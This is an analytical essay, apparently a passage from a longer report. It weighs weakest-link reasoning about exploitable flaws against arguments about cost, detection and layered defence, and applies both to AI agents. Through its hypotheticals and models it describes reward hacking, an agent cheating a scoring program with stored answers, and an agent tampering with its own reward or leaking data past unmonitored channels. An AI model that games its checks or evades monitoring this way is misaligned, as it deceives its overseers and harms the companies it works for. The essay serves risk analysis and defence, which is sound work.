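# Weakest-link reasoning about exploitable flaws and capable AI agents

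## The question and the terms it needs

Weakest-link reasoning is an old argument in computer security that a system is only as secure as its weakest part, because an attacker who breaks any one part can make the whole system fail. People now apply the argument to AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out sequences of actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent that would gain by breaking the rules of its task may need only one flaw that lets it do so. In that case, a low average number of defects in the surrounding software gives little reassurance. Critics answer that real systems are full of defects and mostly stay secure anyway, because few defects are worth the trouble and risk of exploiting.

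A smaller dispute, about simulators, raises most of the same issues as the larger one. Developers often train agents, especially robots, in a simulator, a program that imitates the physical world, because practice there is fast and breaks nothing. The agents often exploit bugs in the simulator, such as when a simulated walker slides along the ground with its legs hooked together. A common reply is that this is irrelevant to agents working in the real world, which has no simulator bugs.

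The reply has some merit. Roboticists call the difference between a simulated and a real environment the reality gap, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) traces it to dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. *Physical AI* (2026) describes one form of it, the "objective gap", in which the simulator's test of success passes something that would fail in reality. Its example is a part that reaches the right depth in a simulated fixture but would not hold in a real one. A robot that has learned to exploit such a gap will simply do its job badly outside the simulator. On this view, the exploit is an engineering problem that a better simulator would fix.

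Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), writing for the AI company DeepMind, answered the objection in *Specification gaming*. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving what its designer intended, and it is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. They had collected around 60 examples. They granted that the simulator cases look "amusing but less interesting", but argued that the bug is incidental. The designer of the walking task had assumed something false about the simulator's physics, and the agent's solution depended on that error. Someone who sets an agent to optimise real traffic might just as wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. Designers seldom state such assumptions, usually because the detail never occurred to them, and complex tasks have more details to miss.

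They went further and turned the objection around. A designer normally assumes that an agent cannot alter the specification of its own task. This holds in a sealed simulator but not in the world, where the reward function is on a computer, the users' preferences are in their heads, and an agent might influence both. Deployment therefore removes the simulator's bugs but adds openings that the simulator did not have.

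The traffic agent was hypothetical in 2020, but automated systems have since found previously unknown bugs in real software. IBM's *The front of the cyber kill chain just moved* describes how Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, in late 2024, and how systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, later found 18 more bugs. People had told those systems to look for bugs, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns an agent that comes upon one while pursuing something else, so it needs separate evidence. The argument also establishes only that exploitable mistakes exist outside simulators, not how many there are or whether one is enough.

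### Terms

Suppose a company asks an agent to make its shipping software faster. A scoring program runs the agent's version on some test orders, measures how long it takes and prints a score. The agent is told to raise the score.

A *flaw* is any feature of a system, rule or scoring method that lets it behave in a way its designers did not intend. If the scoring program uses the same twenty test orders every time, that is a flaw even if every line of its code works as written, because software that merely stored the twenty answers would score very well. One definition of *weakness* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior", is nearly as broad.

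A *vulnerability* is a narrower kind of flaw, one in software that someone can use to break its security. If the operating system under the scoring program lets any user overwrite any other user's files, that is a vulnerability. Official usage is looser, and several of the definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, which count here only as flaws. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, points out that they can arise as early as the design phase and as late as deployment, so careless coding is not the only source. An *exploit* is a working way of using a flaw to get something the designers meant to prevent. For example, the repeated test orders are a flaw, and a finished program containing the twenty answers is an exploit.

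*Flaw density is the average number of flaws per unit of system*, for example per thousand lines of code. Suppose two scoring programs have 2,000 lines each. The first has ten flaws, a density of five per thousand lines, all in the code that lays out the printed report. The second has one flaw, a density of 0.5 per thousand lines, in the code that records the score. The second program is ten times better by this usual measure of quality, but it is the one that an agent seeking a high score could cheat.

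Further terms identify the flaws that matter to a particular agent. A *reachable flaw* is one that the agent can act on from its position and with its permissions. A hole in the company's payroll system is out of reach if the agent's machine has no connection to payroll. A *goal-relevant path* is a sequence of steps from the agent's position to its goal. The ten layout flaws may all be reachable, but none leads to a higher score. In a reference entry, the engineering society IEEE makes the similar point that vulnerabilities do no harm without a capable attacker and a path to them.

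Security researchers draw such paths as a graph. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), the attacker starts at one point and moves along edges, each with a cost, towards a point that carries a reward. When only one point carries a reward, the best defence raises the cost of the lowest-cost route to it by spending the whole budget on the narrowest set of edges that separates the start from the target. The best defence changes when the attacker's goals change. If the attacker values a public web server as well as the database behind it, a defender who guards only the database leaves the web server unprotected. Whether a flaw lies on a path therefore depends on both the agent's goal and the system.

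A *usable flaw* is a reachable flaw on a goal-relevant path that is worth the effort and risk to the agent of using it. This includes the effort of finding the flaw and building an exploit, and the risk that someone notices.

### The two positions

The first position is that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, so the density of flaws doesn't matter. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, uses the name Fortification Principle for the underlying idea that the defender has to defend against every line of attack while the attacker needs only one. Anderson gives the classic calculation in *Why Information Security is Hard*. He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who can spare 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. By Anderson's count, a defender with ten million hours finds 100,000 bugs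 but still has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (His inputs actually imply 10,000 bugs and a chance of about 1%, which makes his case stronger than he states.) He concludes that even a modestly funded attacker can break anything large and complex.

A game theory model in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a similar result. The attacker spends all its resources on one vulnerability picked at random, while the defender must divide its resources equally among all of them. This hurts the defender as much as multiplying the attacker's resources by the number of vulnerabilities. With fifty vulnerabilities, a defender with less than fifty times the attacker's resources loses more than half the time.

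For AI agents, the argument has the extra premise that the search improves. Krakovna and colleagues observed that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, and that the poorer one would settle for something closer to what the designer wanted. A scoring program that was safe with last year's agent may not be safe with this year's, even if the program hasn't changed.

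How far this reasoning holds depends heavily on how much the attacker's and defender's findings overlap. Anderson's model assumes that different testers find different bugs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) describes both cases. If a strong defender fixes a million weaknesses and a weak attacker finds a thousand, the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. But if the defender finds everything the attacker finds and more, the attacker gets nothing. The number of flaws still matters in these models. In Anderson's, fewer bugs mean a longer search, and in the game every extra vulnerability leaves the defender worse off. But the models do make a low average less reassuring in a very large system.

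The second position is that attackers can't use nearly all flaws in practice, because of cost, detection and the lack of second chances. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the claim that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect. The claim treats systems as either secure or insecure, but the practical question is how much an attack would cost and what the attacker would gain. Gaynor argues that defenders are winning as long as finding a flaw and exploiting it unnoticed costs more than the assets are worth. They can achieve this without removing any flaws, by isolating components so that an attacker needs several flaws in a row, making the assets less valuable to steal, or monitoring closely enough to detect an attacker who makes one mistake.

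In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman objects to the metaphor because well-designed systems are not chains. A burglar who beats the weakest lock in a house, for example, still has to deal with the alarm. Pavlovic, who named the Fortification Principle, disputes it on similar grounds, arguing that an attacker who is already inside has to hide every telltale sign because the defenders need to recognise only one. This is directly relevant to the agent in the example, which starts work inside the company's systems.

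Catastrophe is also not the norm. *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?* asks, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) answers that an attack on a mass of people has to be profitable on average. A dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. AI has not obviously changed this yet, since attackers have exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities that AI has discovered, according to Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

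That percentage cannot settle the matter, because 1% of a large number is still many flaws and the first position requires only one. The economic argument is also limited in scope. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) applies it to financially motivated crime against two billion internet users, and accepts that defending against every possible attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings. An agent with one task and one scoring program has no such pool of victims to choose from. The effort and money an attack requires can also change. Gaynor warns that developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to get past, and IBM describes a researcher who used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in the Linux kernel in a hundred runs that cost about $116 in total.

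The two positions conflict less than their slogans suggest, because the first is about what follows if a usable flaw exists and the second is about how rarely one does. Both depend on the expected number of usable flaws, which is flaw density times system size times the fraction of flaws that are reachable, lie on a goal-relevant path and are worth using. People who hold the first position think that system size and capable search keep this number high even when density is low, while those who hold the second think the fraction is tiny.

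### Two meanings of irreversibility

Arguments for the second position often appeal to irreversibility, and the word has two meanings that pull in opposite directions.

One kind of irreversibility protects the defender, because a failed attempt exposes the agent and it gets no second try. If an engineer notices that the shipping software contains stored answers, the company can change the test orders and take the agent off the job. In Hoepman's example of an electronic purse on a smart card, a forger may succeed in raising the balance, but the system compares spending with its own records and blacklists the card, so the abuse is brief. Simulators largely lack this protection, because a new episode begins after a failed one. That is a better reason for caution about simulator results than the claim that reality has no bugs.

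This deterrent varies greatly in strength. Lohn notes that a failure does attackers little harm unless it reveals their methods or infrastructure, and that even exposure matters less when defenders cannot easily repair the flaw, as with some hardware. The deterrent would also have little effect on an agent with no stake in what happens to it after the current task.

In the other sense, the victim cannot go back, because the harm is permanent. This makes a successful attack worse but does not make success less likely. Lohn reports that many writers consider the effects of cyberattacks to have been historically small and reversible, though he adds that this view may undervalue the steady collection of information. *Open questions in physical AI safety* distinguishes digital actions, which an operator can log and roll back, from physical ones, for which every such safeguard is only an estimate.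 The distinction is not exact, since nobody can roll back the theft of a secret.

Either kind can occur without the other. A company that catches its agent with stored answers can rerun the test after an afternoon's delay, but the agent loses its only chance. An agent that leaks a customer database through a channel nobody monitors can do permanent damage and still be able to try again. Only the agent's lack of a second try supports the claim that most flaws are unusable.

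### Five kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on the dispute, and each can establish different things. Probability models can show when a low flaw density implies a low chance of a usable flaw, and how much extra barriers, detection and a limit on retries affect the result. A counterexample from such a model can refute a slogan, but the models cannot show which assumptions fit a given system. Economic models address which flaws an attacker would bother to use. Their results apply to AI agents only to the extent that an agent's costs and aims resemble those of the people modeled.

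Researchers can use field data on attacks to estimate what fraction of known flaws anyone has used. Most of these estimates come from attacks by humans, and they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Experiments, in simulators and with AI agents on realistic tasks, can test whether agents use flaws that nobody asked them to look for and whether more capable agents do so more often, as DeepMind's argument requires. Experimenters can also vary the monitoring and observe the effect, though they have often planted the flaws themselves. The incidents of 2026 involve real systems and real defences. One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires a count of the occasions on which agents had the chance and nothing happened.

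## Probability models: when flaw density matters

A simple model shows when a low flaw density is reassuring. Suppose a system contains N flaws, and each has a small chance q of being usable for a particular agent, independently of the others. A single flaw is unusable with probability 1 − q, so all N are unusable with probability (1 − q)^N. When q is small, this is very close to exp(−Nq). The product Nq is the expected number of usable flaws, Λ, which gives

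P(at least one usable flaw) = 1 − exp(−Λ).

For example, if a system has 1,000 flaws and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being usable, Λ is 1 and P is 63%. If the chances differ between flaws, Λ is the sum of the chances, and the formula remains accurate as long as each chance is small.

Flaw density affects P only through Λ. The number of flaws is density times system size, and q is the product of the fractions of flaws that are security-relevant, reachable and worth using. Halving the density therefore has the same effect on P as halving the system's size or the share of its flaws that the agent can reach.

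### A worked example

In a 2019 column for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, security researcher Dan Geer collected rough estimates of how common flaws and vulnerabilities are. He took 40 flaws per thousand lines of code as typical, from an old rule of thumb of 25 to 50, and cited a figure of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines from the software-testing company Veracode. At those rates, a million lines of code contain 40,000 flaws, of which 100 are vulnerabilities.

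Suppose an agent can reach 5% of the vulnerabilities, and 10% of those are worth using because they lead to its goal with acceptable effort and risk. These percentages are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Λ is then 100 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5, and the chance of at least one usable flaw is 39%. Flaw density matters a great deal in this system, because if the developers cut it tenfold, Λ falls to 0.05 and the chance to 5%.

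If the system is a hundred times larger and everything else stays the same, Λ is 50. Cutting density tenfold lowers Λ to 5, which still leaves the chance of a usable flaw above 99%. Developers would need to cut density almost a thousandfold to lower that chance to 5%. Some real software is this large. Geer cites estimates of 150 million lines for a 2016 Ford pickup truck and 7 million for the Boeing 787, which would give Λ of 75 and 3.5 with the same assumed fractions. But the fractions need not stay the same as systems grow, because an agent confined to one component of a large system may be able to reach no more flaws than it could in a small one.

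The elasticity of P with respect to density is the percentage change in P that follows from a 1% change in density. Differentiating the formula shows that it equals Λ/(exp(Λ) − 1).

| Λ | Chance of a usable flaw | Chance after a tenfold cut in density | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 0.03 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.3% | almost 0 |

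When Λ is well below 1, the chance of a usable flaw is nearly proportional to density, so density is a reasonable measure of safety. When Λ is 5, cutting density by 1% barely changes the chance, and even halving it only lowers the chance from 99% to 92%. A tenfold cut would still be worthwhile, but developers who reduce density gradually would do a lot of work before seeing much benefit.

The main difficulty is estimating Λ. To be on the safe side, Geer assumed that 1% of flaws are vulnerabilities, four times the Veracode rate. That change alone would raise Λ in the million-line example from 0.5 to 2, and P from 39% to 86%. He also guessed that attackers turn one vulnerability in 200 into a working exploit. This happens to equal the assumed 5% times 10%, but he called the guess very conservative and cited data in which 5.8% of the most serious vulnerabilities had some form of exploit. With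 5.8% in place of the assumed fractions, Λ would be 5.8 and a usable flaw would be almost certain. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether density matters in the same million lines.

Counting only vulnerabilities also leaves out flaws like the one in the shipping example, where the scoring program reuses the same twenty test orders. That flaw doesn't compromise security, but it is enough for an agent seeking a high score. The million lines contain 39,900 flaws that are not vulnerabilities. If one in 10,000 of them helped the agent towards its goal, they would add about 4 to Λ, eight times what the vulnerabilities contribute.

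### How an average hides clustering

Λ is an average, so it doesn't show how flaws are distributed across systems. Suppose 100 systems have 500 usable flaws between them, an average of five each. If the flaws are scattered at random, an agent placed in a randomly chosen system has a 99% chance of being in one that has at least one usable flaw. If all 500 are in ten badly written systems, that chance is only 10%, though the average is still five.

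Statisticians often describe cases between these extremes with the negative binomial distribution. It applies when each system has its own expected number of flaws and those expected numbers vary in a particular way (a gamma distribution) around the overall average Λ. A parameter k measures how evenly the flaws are spread, and a small k means that a few systems have most of them. The chance of at least one usable flaw is then

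P = 1 − (1 + Λ/k)^(−k).

With Λ = 5 and k = 0.2, again an assumed value, P is 48%, compared with 99% under the simple formula. Just over half the systems have no usable flaw, and the rest have an average of about ten. For any given average, this kind of unevenness always lowers the chance that a randomly chosen system has a usable flaw, so the simple formula gives the worst case.

Clustering also makes a tenfold cut in density slightly less effective. Starting from Λ = 5, the cut lowers P by 54% (from 48% to 22%) when k is 0.2, and by 60% (from 99% to 39%) without clustering. The worst systems may still have usable flaws after an across-the-board improvement. Fixing or replacing those systems, if they could be identified, would work better than improving every system equally.

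How reassuring this is depends on who chooses the system. An agent assigned to a single system may well be in one without a usable flaw. But if an agent can move between ten such systems, each with an independent 48% chance of a usable flaw, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them has one. The same probability applies to a company that runs copies of an agent in ten such systems and would be harmed if any copy misbehaved.

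Some evidence suggests that vulnerabilities are unevenly spread in real software. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, to the release that introduced each one. Releases 2.4 and 2.8 each added or changed about 400,000 lines, but during the study people reported 14 vulnerabilities in the code from 2.4 and none in the code from 2.8. Ozment and Schechter suggest that release 2.4 stood out partly because it added security software, such as an encryption library, which attracts people looking for vulnerabilities. Some of the unevenness may therefore reflect how thoroughly people searched different parts of the code.

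The study also found no significant correlation between the amount of code in a release and the number of vulnerabilities in it. Only eight releases were old enough to compare, so the test was weak, but the result is a reason not to rely on density times size to predict the number of vulnerabilities in any single system. The average density was 0.0066 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines, about one fifteenth of the Veracode figure. That gap may reflect careful programming, undiscovered vulnerabilities or different ways of counting.

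### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

In the formula, whether a flaw is worth using depends partly on the effort of finding it. In Anderson's example of the lone attacker, there are a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find on average, so testing finds about one bug every 1,000 hours. The attacker, who tests for 1,000 hours a year, expects to find one bug in that time, and the defender, with 10,000 times as many hours, expects to find 10,000.

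Those 10,000 bugs are 1% of the total, so after a year the defender has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. At this rate, the chance rises to about 10% after ten years and reaches 50% only after 69 years, whereas Anderson expects the defender to have found the bug after ten years.

In the example, the attacker expects to find one bug a year, so Λ is 1 and the chance of finding at least one is 63%. If the defender first spends ten million hours testing over a full year and fixes every bug it finds, Λ falls to 0.99 and the attacker's chance drops by less than half a percentage point.

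This shows that testing at random is a poor way to stop such an attacker, but density still matters considerably at Λ = 1. Anderson considers the case where only 1% of the bugs are critical to security. The lone attacker's Λ is then 0.01, and the chance of success in a year is about 1%. Anderson replies that the attacker can recruit 100 volunteers or trade discoveries with other attackers, which still takes far less effort than an effective defence would. Λ is proportional to both search effort and density, so a hundredfold increase in one cancels a hundredfold cut in the other. If AI makes searching much easier, a density that was low enough for human attackers may no longer be low enough.

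Anderson suggested two better solutions. A single change may remove a whole class of bugs, such as a new compiler that eliminates a common type of memory error. Designers could also make the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find all its bugs, although he expected software vendors to resist this because it would make application developers' work harder.

The example makes the extreme assumption that every bug is equally hard to find. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* also gives a model in which difficulty varies. Testers remove the easy bugs early, and the harder ones that remain cause failures less often. Under certain assumptions, the failure rate after t hours of testing is roughly K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code, so doubling the total testing time roughly halves the failure rate. When difficulty varies, the attacker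 and the defender are also more likely to find the same bugs, because both will find the easy ones. The example's 1% overlap is therefore probably too low for real software.

But testers differ in more than the time they spend. Anderson notes that a program may seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, and then quickly reveal several bugs to somebody else. A new AI model that searches differently from earlier testers could also quickly find bugs they missed, and the hours they spent testing would be a poor guide to how many.

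### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

Anderson's conclusion holds only if there are so many bugs that two testers seldom find the same one. In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities in general are sparse or dense. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains that fixing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand, in which case the effort would be better spent on something else.

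In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used public records to test whether vulnerabilities are sparse. If they are, each discovery leaves noticeably fewer to find, and reports about a given version of a program should become less frequent as it ages. He found no statistically significant slowdown in any of the four operating systems he examined. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that the supply of vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited.

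That is weaker than a finding that the rate is constant. Rescorla had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities for each operating system, few enough that a moderate decline could go undetected. When he pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities in his data, he found a decline but warned that pooling exaggerates it. The fitted curve implies that people find half the vulnerabilities in about 2.8 years (his text gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another). At that rate, a particular vulnerability would have roughly a 20% chance of being found within a year, compared with 1% in Anderson's example. Rescorla thought there might be a mixture of some obvious vulnerabilities that several people find and a large remainder that hardly anyone finds.

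Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD in response. They used the project's complete history of changes to date each vulnerability, which was not reliably possible with Rescorla's database. Among the vulnerabilities already in the software at the start of the 7.5-year study period, reports fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. They estimated that people had found 67.6% of these vulnerabilities by the end. Since people had found 87, the estimate implies that about 40 were left.

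This is good evidence that people can use up the supply of vulnerabilities in at least one carefully maintained system. But this is slow, since half the reported vulnerabilities survived for at least 2.6 years, and 40 remaining vulnerabilities are more than enough for an attacker who needs one. Neither study could measure how hard people were searching, so a fall in reports could mean that there was less to find or that fewer people were looking.

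In 2015, Geer still considered it an open question whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, and proposed using a method from wildlife biology to find out. To estimate how many frogs live in a pond, a biologist catches and marks 41, releases them, and later catches 62. If six of the 62 are marked, then about a tenth of the population is marked, so the pond holds about 420 frogs. Similarly, two teams could test the same program and use the number of vulnerabilities they both find to estimate how many neither has found. A large overlap would suggest that vulnerabilities are sparse.

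The method assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find. If both teams mostly find the easy ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low, which is the more dangerous error. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, raises two further objections to using the method with automated testing that feeds random inputs to a program. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the tests are not statistically independent.

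Spring also quotes Schneier as leaning towards the view that vulnerabilities are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that removing the easy ones still greatly improves security. He quotes Geer as leaning towards the view that they are scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. Spring himself argues that the supply is effectively unlimited. He relies on the theorem that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, and argues that a procedure for listing every vulnerability in any program would have to solve that problem first. He recommends that organisations focus on distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand attack.

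The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims a general method for proving that software has no vulnerabilities. It does not show that a typical program has many vulnerabilities, let alone that an attacker could find them with realistic effort. Spring acknowledges that programmers can prove particular security properties of particular programs. A short scoring program might be simple enough for such a proof.

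### When defenders can find everything

The same program can behave as though its vulnerabilities were dense when people search a little and sparse when they search a lot. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show this with a model of two sides looking for vulnerabilities in the same software. The software has N vulnerabilities. An attacker with effort A finds A of them at random, and a defender with effort D finds and fixes D of them, also at random, until either side has found all N. The attacker can expect to be left with

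min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

vulnerabilities that the defender has missed.

Suppose there are ten vulnerabilities and the attacker and defender search with equal effort. If each finds one, there is a 90% chance that the defender has missed the one the attacker found, so the expected number of vulnerabilities known only to the attacker is 0.9. If each finds five, the defender has missed half of the attacker's five on average, and the expected number rises to 2.5. If each finds all ten, it falls to zero. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Anderson's example, in which the attacker finds one bug and the defender finds 10,000 out of a million, is far towards the low end of search effort.

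The expected number of usable flaws understates the risk for someone worried about even one. If both sides make an effort of nine, the expected number is back down to 0.9, and the defender has fixed nine vulnerabilities out of ten. But the attacker has also found nine out of ten, so there is a 90% chance that it has found the one that remains. With equal efforts in this model, the attacker's chance of success stays at or above 90% until the defender finds the last vulnerability, when it falls to zero. Weakest-link reasoning is therefore nearly right in this model unless the defender's coverage is complete, in which case it is completely wrong.

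Complete coverage requires that the number of vulnerabilities be finite, that the defender's methods can reach all of them, and that developers not introduce new ones faster than the defender removes old ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave new vulnerabilities out of their basic model, but they state the last condition explicitly when they discuss automated search. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that real systems rarely stay unchanged and that even a fix can introduce a new vulnerability. If developers add 100 vulnerabilities a year and defenders find half of the existing stock every 2.5 years, for example, the stock levels off at about 360 instead of approaching zero.

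For a discovery to help defenders, the fix must also be installed on the machines at risk before an attacker exploits the vulnerability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a patch is ready on the day of disclosure for about 80% of vulnerabilities, but that users are often much slower to install it. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They argue that many organisations have invested little in defence because attackers had little reason to target them. In the model, more searching would still help attackers against such organisations, even if it came to help a large technology company defend itself.

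The effect of AI also depends on how it improves the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may overlap more in the vulnerabilities they find than human testers do, and a larger overlap favours the defender. CSET separates the speed of a search from its creativity. In its model, testers find vulnerabilities at a rate that starts high and then declines. A faster search of the same kind uses up the supply sooner, perhaps before the software is released. A more creative search keeps finding new vulnerabilities for longer, which may leave more for attackers to use and for defenders to fix. An agent that thinks of methods its developers didn't would bring this second, harmful kind of improvement, at least until the developers had access to an equally inventive agent.

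All these conditions are easier to meet for a small, stable program than for a company's whole network. The defender might realistically find every vulnerability in the 2,000-line scoring program from the earlier example. Finding every flaw would be harder, because whether the program's behaviour counts as a flaw depends on what its designers intended, and they may never have written that down.

### Many unlikely routes to catastrophe

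Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, has applied similar reasoning to the future of AI. He argues that AI could lead to catastrophe by many separate routes, so the total risk may be substantial even if each route is unlikely. Showing one by one that the scenarios are far-fetched therefore does not show that the total risk is small.

The arithmetic is the same as for flaws. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The argument is valid, and it is a good answer to critics who treat the most detailed scenario as the only one. The total risk depends on the number of routes, the probability of each and how much they depend on one another. Ten independent routes with a 0.1% chance each give a total of about 1%.

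The argument's main weakness is that the routes may be connected. Suppose all ten routes first require the same event, such as the development of a highly capable AI system with harmful goals, and that event has a 10% chance. Each route can still have a 5% chance overall if it has a 50% chance of succeeding once the event occurs, but the total cannot exceed 10%, compared with 40% for independent routes. If the connections are unknown, the total for ten routes at 5% each could be anywhere from 5% (if they all succeed or fail together) to 50% (if no two can succeed together).

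Adding up the probabilities of the listed routes can also give a total that is too high or too low. The total will be too high if an author splits one scenario into several variants and gives each the probability of the original. It may be too low because the list includes only the routes that somebody has thought of, and a capable agent might find others. Many scenarios also need several steps to succeed, which lowers the probability that each route adds to the total.

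Sotala's argument is therefore most useful as a check on reasoning about AI risk. It shows that catastrophe isn't necessarily unlikely just because each route to it is, but it doesn't provide the probabilities. Researchers can at least count reported software vulnerabilities and measure the code in which they were found. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so an estimate of the total probability depends much more on judgement about which routes are real and what they have in common.

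## Models of layered defence, detection and limited retries

The formula in the previous section assumes that one usable flaw is enough, but many attacks need several in a row. Someone stealing customer data, for example, may have to enter a company's network, gain access to the database and then get the data past the company's filters. The attacker can still choose the easiest path, but every step on it has to work.

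Layered defence puts several barriers in sequence, all of which an attacker must pass. If three independent barriers each have an expected number of usable flaws Λ, the chance that all three have at least one is (1 − exp(−Λ))³. When Λ is 0.05, the chance of a way through is 4.9% with one barrier and 0.012% with three. When Λ is 5, it falls only from 99.3% to 98%. Layers therefore help most when each barrier is fairly sound. They also make flaw density matter more. Starting from Λ = 0.5, a tenfold cut in density lowers the chance of a way through about eightfold with one barrier and about 500-fold with three.

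These figures hold only if every path passes through all the barriers. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check this for AI agents. The assessor splits a harmful outcome into objectives that must all be met and lists the routes to each one. Each objective gets the rating of its easiest route, and the outcome gets the rating of its hardest objective. They applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in a scenario where a malicious customer tries to steal other customers' records. The customer has to manipulate the agent and get the data out. Isolating some of the agent's tools from the network closed one way out but left others open, so the risk kept the highest rating. Restricting all of them lowered the risk to moderate, even though the agent was as easy to manipulate as before.

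The rule can overestimate or underestimate the chance of a successful attack when it is applied to probabilities. Suppose an attack must achieve two objectives, and each route to either one has an independent 50% chance of success. The rule gives 50% regardless of the number of routes, but the true chance is 25% with one route to each objective and 77% with three. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk from several moderately likely routes, and they recommend also looking at the full set of routes.

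### The intruder's dilemma

An attack with several steps also gives defenders several chances to notice it. Security specialists often call the Fortification Principle the "defender's dilemma". Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, pointed out that intruders have a similar problem, because the defender needs to detect only one sign of their presence to start responding. Pavlovic later made the same point. Bejtlich added that a larger intrusion is more likely to be noticed because it leaves signs on more systems.

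Detection follows the same arithmetic as weakest-link reasoning, except that here the defender needs only one success. Let the detection rate q be the probability that someone who can respond notices a given attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that defenders notice at least one of m attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^m. With a detection rate of 5%, this chance is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45.

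Zeltser's *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage* recommends choke points, such as a single login system for all of a company's online services, so that every attack path runs through a place the defenders watch. It also cites the security specialist David Bianco's observation that attackers usually know the target's systems imperfectly. Defenders have less of this advantage over an agent that a company has put to work inside its own systems, perhaps with access to the documentation.

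Bejtlich acknowledged that his argument depends on what defenders can see. Security teams often don't control the computers they are supposed to protect. If a machine keeps no useful records, q is zero for every attempt on it, so repeated attempts don't raise the chance of detection.

Detecting an attack also doesn't help without an effective response. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in simulated company networks. In one network, a small defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than a leading model. But it failed to replace compromised credentials and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

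### Barriers that must all fail

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how many barriers a defender would need against very large numbers of AI attackers. Suppose each of n independent barriers fails against a given attack with probability p. One attack gets past all of them with probability pⁿ, so the chance that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is

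L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

In Lohn's example p is 0.43, which means that each barrier fails almost half the time. Ten such barriers keep the risk from five attacks at about 0.1%, and about 27 keep the risk from five million attacks at the same level. Each added barrier lets the defender withstand about 2.3 times as many attacks, so about 17 extra barriers can offset a millionfold increase in attacks, even though every barrier is a weak link.

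In a sequence of barriers, the strongest can matter more than the weakest. Lohn gives the extreme case of two barriers, one that always fails and one that never does. Their average failure rate is 50%, but no attack gets through. The formula assumes that all the barriers are equally strong, which gives the weakest defence for a given average failure rate.

The formula also assumes that attacks are independent. Today's large-scale attacks mostly repeat one technique, and Lohn notes that against a given target they typically all succeed or all fail. Against ten barriers, five million independent attacks would almost certainly include a success, whereas five million identical ones would together have a 0.02% chance of success. Copies of one AI model probably fall between these extremes, since they can vary their approach but may share blind spots. In an earlier paper, *Defense in Depth*, Lohn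 (2019) found that similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among barriers hurts.

Running 27 barriers at once is difficult in practice. Lohn acknowledges that barriers can slow down work, annoy users and cost money. If each barrier also independently blocked 1% of legitimate actions by mistake, 27 barriers would block 24% of them.

### Barriers that buy time

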